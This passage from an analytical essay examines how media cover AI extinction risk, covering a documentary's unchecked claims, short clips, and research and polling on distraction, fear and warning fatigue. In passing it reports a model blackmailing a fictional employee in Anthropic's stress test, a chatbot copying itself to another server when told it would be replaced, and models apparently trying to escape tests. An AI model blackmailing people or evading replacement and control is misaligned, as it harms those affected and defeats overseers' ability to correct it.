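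The charge of false balance is harder to sustain, because experts disagree about the risk of extinction. Weiss-Blatt contrasts the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li with Yudkowsky, whom she calls the author of Harry Potter fan fiction. He did write it, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who can't be dismissed as non-experts, share much of his concern.

Weiss-Blatt is more convincing about facts the film failed to check. Roher asks whether anybody taught Anthropic's model to blackmail a fictional employee, and Jeffrey Ladish, who works on AI risk, says it learned to on its own. Weiss-Blatt points out that the researchers went through hundreds of prompts before they got this result. Ladish may have meant only that nobody had told the model to use blackmail, but viewers needed to know how much work had gone into creating the situation.

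Leahy also claims that selling a sandwich is more heavily regulated than developing AI. Weiss-Blatt replies that existing laws, including those on discrimination and consumer protection, apply to AI. They do, but they mostly govern how companies use AI and treat customers, while Leahy was talking about developing AI. By the time the film came out, California's SB 53 regulated frontier developers directly, so his comparison was at least out of date.

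Roher also let claims from people other than the pessimists go unchecked. Hao says in the film that data centres put people at risk of running out of drinking water. Weiss-Blatt cites figures from Maricopa County in Arizona, where data centres used about 905 million gallons in a year and golf courses used 29 billion. A county-wide total can't rule out a shortage in one town, but Roher could have asked Hao which town she meant.

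The film's defenders value its honesty about Roher's own fear. In *Movie Review*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) calls it "a brilliant piece of work" and about as good as it could realistically have been. He thinks it succeeds because Roher really did have a child, panic and go looking for hope. He also thinks that Roher asked good non-technical questions and that the optimists partly fooled him. Improve the News' *The AI Doc* summarises the favourable argument that the approaching birth of Roher's child makes abstract dangers feel real, and that the film includes ordinary people in a debate that usually happens in boardrooms.

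These are good reasons for making a personal film, but they don't answer the complaint about checking. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* described the film as more anxious than technically rigorous. Roher could have kept the anxiety and added a caption explaining how Anthropic set up its blackmail test.

### Clips, short videos and paid creators

Far more people will see a one-minute clip than an hour-long conversation, and an editor can cut very different clips from the same hour. In the Carnegie interview, Soares said that "humanity dies as a side effect" if somebody builds a superintelligence that is indifferent to people. Later he said of the wider problem of dangerous technology, "I think it's solvable," although he thinks humanity is nowhere near a solution for AI. Either quote would make a good short video, but the video would leave out the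 qualification.

Some stories have already lost detail by the time they reach the media. In July 2025 Hinton told an audience at the Royal Institution in London, "If you sleep well tonight, you may not have understood this lecture." According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), he described researchers telling a chatbot that they would replace it, then discovering that it had copied itself to another server. To tell whether this was an escape or a stress test, a listener would need to know what instructions the chatbot had received and whether the servers were real, but an editor in a hurry would cut those details first.

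A programme's staff may choose the most extreme line to promote an episode, because clips are also advertisements. In October 2024 the podcast For Humanity interviewed a founder of the protest group Stop AI. Weiss-Blatt reports that it promoted the episode with his words "I'm willing to DIE for this". The host removed the episode from Apple, Spotify and YouTube after the founder disappeared in November 2025, when his group feared he might attack AI company staff. Removing it was understandable, but listeners who had already heard it got no correction.

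Companies and campaigners can also pay online creators to promote their message. A safety group might sponsor a science presenter to explain loss of control, and an industry group might sponsor a lifestyle presenter to show how AI helps with homework. Both sponsors are paying for the trust that viewers already have in someone they watch every week. An honest creator names the sponsor at the start, but a 30-second clip copied from the middle of the video won't include that disclosure.

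View counts exaggerate how much of this people take in. Since March 2025 YouTube has counted a view of a short video as soon as it starts to play, so a million views may include many people who swiped past within a second. A podcast download doesn't mean that someone listened to the whole episode either. Coxon's thread showed that a warning can also reach a huge audience without a video.

### What a long conversation adds and loses

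Soares was more careful in conversation than in the title of his book, and a news report would have had room for perhaps one of his qualifications. He told Bateman that models had already appeared to try to escape in laboratory tests, then added that they might only have been playing a role and that it was hard to know how much to read into the results. He refused to give a date for superintelligence. He said his ban would let people keep ChatGPT, self-driving cars and AI for medical research. Near the end he said, "I'm not here saying we're going to die", and compared AI to the ozone problem, which governments had noticed and acted on.

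Nobody checked what Soares said, though. He told Bateman that about 49% of the field saw more than a 10% chance that AI "just kills us all". That is within the range that Grace and colleagues found, but he left out the limits of their survey. He also said that the ozone layer had healed, although scientists expect a full recovery to take decades more. Bateman let both statements pass, as most people would in conversation.

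Bateman gave his audience some sense of proportion by saying that most AI safety researchers disagree with Soares about whether the problem can be solved. He had to say this himself because there was no other guest. Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) invited both Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who doubts that extinction should be the priority, and asked them to look for common ground. Each could object as soon as the other overstated something. This works only if both guests know the same evidence, and even then they can share a mistake.

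Podcasts are rarely live, so producers have time to check claims before release. Bateman could have recorded one more sentence about the survey: "That question also covered people losing power permanently, and most of the researchers invited didn't answer."

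## What coverage does to its audience: distraction, fear and warning fatigue

Critics of extinction warnings often question the warnings' effect on the public as well as their accuracy. Some say the warnings distract from harm that AI already does. Others think they frighten people into giving up, or that repeated warnings will wear out an audience that may need to listen later. A true and carefully worded warning could have any of these effects, so a warning that has them isn't necessarily alarmist.

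### Distraction

Natasha Lennard argued in The Intercept in September 2026 that executives' doomsaying distracts from the harms AI already causes. The argument dates back to at least 2023. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper about how societies judge extreme risks, quotes an editorial from that year in the journal Nature that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. But its committee did not rule out a catastrophe.

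The distraction argument has three premises: attention is limited, so more for one subject means less for others; talk of extinction takes attention from AI's present harms rather than from sport or tax policy; and people do less about present harms when those harms get less attention. The second premise is the doubtful one. An editor who makes room for Jacob Coxon's resignation may drop an article about facial recognition, but could just as easily drop one about a football transfer.

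Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction argument on readers in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the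 harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Rating of immediate harms | First or second experiment | Third experiment |
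|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | Up 0.18 | Up 0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Up 0.36, not significant | Up 0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | Down 0.42, borderline | Up 0.11, not significant |

"Not significant" means that chance could easily have produced the difference, after a correction for the many hypotheses tested. The drop of 0.42 is the only result that looks like distraction, and it just missed the usual threshold. It did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger, and that is a good reason to attribute it to chance. But half the people in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so the third could have missed an effect confined to Britain.

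In every group of the third experiment, including the one that had just read about extinction, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than extinction, and more likely to do so. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Their title goes further and says there is no distraction.

The experiments measured people's beliefs just after they had read five headlines, so the results don't show what months of coverage would do. Participants could also give every harm the top score, whereas editors have limited space and legislative committees have limited time. Lennard and the House of Lords could therefore still be right about newsrooms or parliaments, even if they are wrong about readers.

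Researchers could test the claim about newsrooms by tracking both the number of articles about present harms and their share of all articles about AI's harms. Suppose a newspaper normally publishes 20 articles a week about AI's harms, 16 of them about present ones. After a dramatic resignation it publishes 50, 20 of them about present harms. The share has fallen from 80% to 40%, which a critic could cite as proof of distraction, but readers are getting four more articles about present harms than before. The critic would have a much better case if the number had dropped to ten.

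Nobody seems to have published such a count for September 2026. Allaham and colleagues found that existential risks appeared in under 3% of articles about AI in the years up to October 2024, which suggests that the topic got too little coverage to crowd out much else.

Whether fear of AI catastrophe distracts lawmakers from present harms depends largely on the remedy they pursue. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted mandatory safeguards and "a comprehensive testing regime". Such tests could catch a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice as well as a model that resists control, so time spent on them would also help address present harms. A treaty banning superintelligence would not help someone whose mortgage application an algorithm had wrongly rejected, and negotiating it would take time from other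 work.

The public still appears to worry about other effects of AI. A month after Coxon's thread, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a poll in which about eight in ten American adults thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. A Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the article worried most about job losses, including his own. *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026) found that concern about AI's effects on the environment and education had also risen, especially among young adults.

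Both sides of this dispute may also be overlooking people outside wealthy countries, so a newspaper that balanced the two subjects could still leave those people out. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the fear of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms properly describes what AI may do in the global South. It gives misinformation in Kenya as an example of harm that began before today's chatbots.

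### Fear

A respectable theory supports the idea that frightening news makes people give up. In 1992 Kim Witte, an American communication researcher, published the extended parallel process model, which describes how people respond to a frightening message. They first judge how bad the threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems slight, they ignore the message. If it seems serious, they ask whether anything would help and whether they could do it themselves. Witte called their answer to those two questions efficacy.

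People who see a serious threat try to control the danger if they think they can do something useful about it. If they feel helpless, they try to control their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that whoever warned them is manipulating them.

Radon is a radioactive gas that can seep into houses and cause lung cancer. If a leaflet about radon explains that a cheap test will detect it and better ventilation will remove it, a worried householder will probably buy the test. Without that information, the same householder may put the leaflet in a drawer and try not to think about the gas.

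Like the leaflet without the test, much of the coverage of Coxon's resignation gave readers nothing they could do themselves. Under Witte's model, we would expect some readers to respond by avoiding the subject or calling Coxon a fraud.

The evidence from other subjects is less gloomy. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples, totalling 27,372 people. It compared the attitudes, intentions and behaviour of people who had received a frightening message with those of people who had received a milder one or none. Frightening messages moved people in the intended direction by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who received one would be more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

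Messages worked better when they told people they could do something effective, but the researchers found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired. These findings support the efficacy part of Witte's model and count against the popular belief that fear without a remedy makes people do less.

How far this applies to AI is uncertain. Research on fear has mostly dealt with health and safety, where people can protect themselves by getting vaccinated or wearing a seat belt. No individual can take a similar precaution against superintelligence. A worried reader can vote, write to a politician or join a protest, but these will seem useful only to someone who thinks politicians can control the technology.

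There is a little evidence about AI itself. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports on a talk Nate Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026. He spoke for about 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments with the physicist Greg Kestin for another 35, and then took questions. Of roughly 180 people in the audience, 89 filled in a questionnaire both before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

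The people who knew least about the arguments changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about them, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Newcomers also became more confident, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, after about an hour with a single advocate. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people had updated their beliefs. They may be right, but hearing one side argued well for an hour could make an audience more confident whether or not that side is correct.

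The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, whereas despair would presumably have made people less interested in doing anything. But agreeing with a statement is much easier than acting on it, and the questionnaire had no questions about action. The study also had no control group, its participants had chosen to attend, and one of its two authors was the speaker whose persuasiveness it measured.

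In late May and early June 2026, The Argument, a political magazine, polled 3,008 American voters. About a quarter thought extinction by AI likely, but only 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. This gap between belief and action may reflect paralysis, but it could equally mean that people expect the danger to arrive long after the next election, or that they don't know whom to vote for. Ortutay and Sanders report that few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, and Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters thought neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough. In Witte's terms, these voters may see a threat but have little faith in the people who could act on it.

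The Argument's staff expected opinion to change quickly if the danger stopped being theoretical. They compared it to abortion, where polls had not shown how strongly voters would react to the end of Roe v. Wade until the Supreme Court overturned it.

### Warning fatigue

Warning fatigue is a decline in people's response to warnings after hearing many of them. It can come from false alarms, which give people reason to trust the next warning less, or from repetition alone, since even a true message becomes dull. Most of the useful research is about false alarms in weather forecasting, where warnings are frequent and everyone soon finds out which were right.

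*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) examined American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with a higher false-alarm ratio, which is the share of tornado warnings not followed by a tornado. This held even after the study accounted for other differences between the places. A one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

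They did not observe anyone ignoring a siren, so something else about those places could explain part of the difference. But the result fits the worry that false alarms lead people to ignore warnings, and the effect was large, about the same size as the effect of giving people more time to take shelter. A weather service that issued warnings more freely to miss fewer tornadoes could therefore lose as many lives through distrust as it saved.

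*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) found a weaker effect in an experiment. Participants decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, and faced a large penalty if the roads froze unsalted. A computer program advised them, and the researchers varied how often it gave false alarms. Participants trusted and followed the program less when it gave many false alarms, but modest changes in the rate made little difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing improved their decisions more.

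The experiment suggests that reporters should include an expert's probability when there is one. But deciding whether to salt the roads is much easier than judging AI risk, because participants can learn over many nights what a 30% chance of ice means.

Experience misleads people about a disaster that can happen only once. Suppose experts issued ten separate warnings over a century, each giving a 10% chance of human extinction, and every figure was exactly right. Humanity's chance of surviving all ten would be 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. In the other 65% of cases, nobody would be left to confirm that the experts had been right. Any survivors would therefore remember ten warnings and no disaster, and might reasonably feel that the experts had raised false alarms.

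So a record of false alarms is weaker evidence against an extinction warning than against a tornado siren. But people will probably react to both in the same way, and deadlines make this worse. If headlines say that AI may kill everyone by 2030, many readers will think in 2031 that the warning failed, although Evan Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036.

Reporters can lessen the problem by also covering testable predictions. A researcher who fears loss of control might predict that models will break out of test environments within a year. If they do, readers have a reason to take the next warning seriously, and otherwise readers have a fair reason to trust that researcher less.

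The polls show no clear sign of fatigue about AI. In April 2023, 46% of Americans polled by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned that AI might "cause the end of the human race". When YouGov (2023) asked again in November, 43% were. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* describes a survey with nearly the same wording, in which the figure was 36% by the end of 2024.

Fatigue could explain that decline, but so could a shortage of warnings, since news about extinction had become rarer after 2023. Concern later recovered, at least among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61% of them were concerned in 2026, compared with 42% in 2023. If the warnings of 2023 had permanently worn people out, liberals' concern would not have risen like this.

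### What the pollsters asked

Several pollsters surveyed Americans in the weeks after Coxon's resignation. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a poll commissioned by Politico. CBS News ran its own poll under the headline *Will AI harm humans?*, and the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed at the end of September. The table compares these with the older YouGov polls and an April 2023 poll by the research group Rethink Priorities.

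| Pollster, date and sample | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023, 20,810 US adults | Concern about the possibility that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Rethink Priorities, 14 April 2023, 2,444 US adults | Likelihood that AI causes extinction within 10 years, and within 50 | 9% and 22% at least moderately likely |
| YouGov, 20 November 2023, 1,989 US adults | Same as in April | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
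| MarketingProfs, 27 November to 3 December 2024, 1,110 US adults | Nearly the same as YouGov | 36% very or somewhat concerned |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 US adults | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate, significant or "almost certain" |
| CBS News, published 18 September 2026, US adults | Worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | Most worry |
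| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September 2026, US adults | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

Measured fear of extinction fell from 46% to 9% within eleven days in April 2023, then reached 73% in 2026. These figures differ mostly because the pollsters asked about different things, so they don't show a single trend.

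"Concerned" describes a feeling, and people can be concerned about something they consider very unlikely, as parents are about kidnapping. "Likely" refers to probability. "A moderate risk" is harder to interpret, because it can describe the probability, the size of the harm or both. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, the median answer among the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed, could honestly say that they were very concerned, that extinction was unlikely and that the risk was moderate. They would count as worried in two of these polls and unworried in a third.

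Answers also depend on the time limit, and more than twice as many people thought extinction at least moderately likely within 50 years as within ten. When YouGov asked about possible causes of extinction, 44% said AI was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, and 70% said the same of nuclear weapons. Rethink Priorities' respondents ranked AI last among the five specific threats they compared, and only about 4% chose it as the most likely.

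Some polls also describe milder outcomes than others. Quinnipiac's wording, "could potentially threaten" human survival, is easier to agree with than YouGov's, because something can threaten survival without ending it. CBS asked about harm to people, which AI could cause without threatening humanity.

Even a comparison between the parties depends on the wording. The parties were much closer on whether a risk exists than on how serious AI's risks are. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate risk. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that a few days later, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious".

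### How journalists reported the polls

Headline writers turned the Politico result into three different claims. The Express Tribune's "see risk" is close to what people answered. Common Dreams wrote that 63% "fear" AI could end humanity, and Landymore (2026) went further in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*.

The poll can't support "terrified", because respondents rated a risk rather than describing how they felt. According to Landymore, 37% called the risk significant or almost certain, 26% called it "moderate", and 22% thought it very small or nonexistent, so there is a majority only if the "moderate" group is included. This is alarmism about public opinion, and it could spread, because readers who hear that most people are terrified may conclude that they should be too.

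The 17% who answered "almost certain" might have meant that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, or only that it almost certainly could, which many people would say of nuclear weapons. A reporter who wrote that one American in six expects to die because of AI would be choosing the more dramatic reading without evidence.

Support for stopping AI development varied just as much with the options offered. The Politico poll gave people two main options, and 48% preferred to pause because AI was already "good enough", while 31% preferred to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS summarised its findings as a wish to slow AI but not stop it. Campaigners for a pause can accurately cite the Politico poll, and their opponents can accurately cite the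 CBS poll.

### Did the coverage change people's minds?

High levels of concern after weeks of heavy coverage do not prove that the coverage caused them. Pollsters would need to have asked the same question shortly before 8 September 2026 and again afterwards to measure a change, and other events could still explain it. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by their models in July. Arguments over jobs and data centres continued throughout the year, and the midterm elections were approaching.

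Public opinion of AI had been getting worse for months. In a Bentley University and Gallup survey reported by Semafor, nearly four in ten American adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a similar trend in March. By then, 55% of Americans polled by Quinnipiac said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives.

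Quinnipiac repeated that question in September, after the resignation, the newscasts and the warnings from executives. The result was 53%, almost unchanged after one of the most intense periods of AI coverage so far. But the question is about daily life, and somebody could become much more afraid of extinction while still finding a chatbot useful at work.

The difference between liberals and conservatives is also hard to explain by coverage alone. Between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI ending humanity rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by one among conservatives. The two groups may have followed different media, and may also have been influenced by politicians, since Trump opposed slowing AI down and called the extinction fears a hoax. YouGov compared only two years, so the rise among liberals could have happened at any point between them, including before Coxon was known outside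 Anthropic.

Worry can also increase how much coverage people see, because editors publish more about subjects that already worry their readers, and worried people seek out more news. Using AI tools may also affect how worried people are. In the YouGov survey about causes of extinction, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them.

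The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi are better evidence of cause because the researchers assigned headlines to readers at random. They make it likely that the September coverage raised some people's sense of the danger. But we can't infer how large or lasting that rise was from an effect of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, measured immediately. A pollster who happened to be interviewing people on both 7 and 9 September could better estimate its size by comparing the two days' answers. Interviewing the same people again several months later would show whether it lasted.

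Whatever its cause, public concern about AI is more about people misusing it than about AI acting alone. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. In the same poll, 74% said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Respondents to the Politico poll were less cynical about the industry's warnings than some critics are. About half thought that AI leaders who warned of human extinction believed what they said, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

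People agreed far more about remedies than about the danger. Eighty-six per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Quinnipiac fairly mentioned that drawback, but did not specify what the standards would contain, who would write them or what would happen to a company that failed to meet them. Support may shrink when legislators have to settle those details in a real bill.
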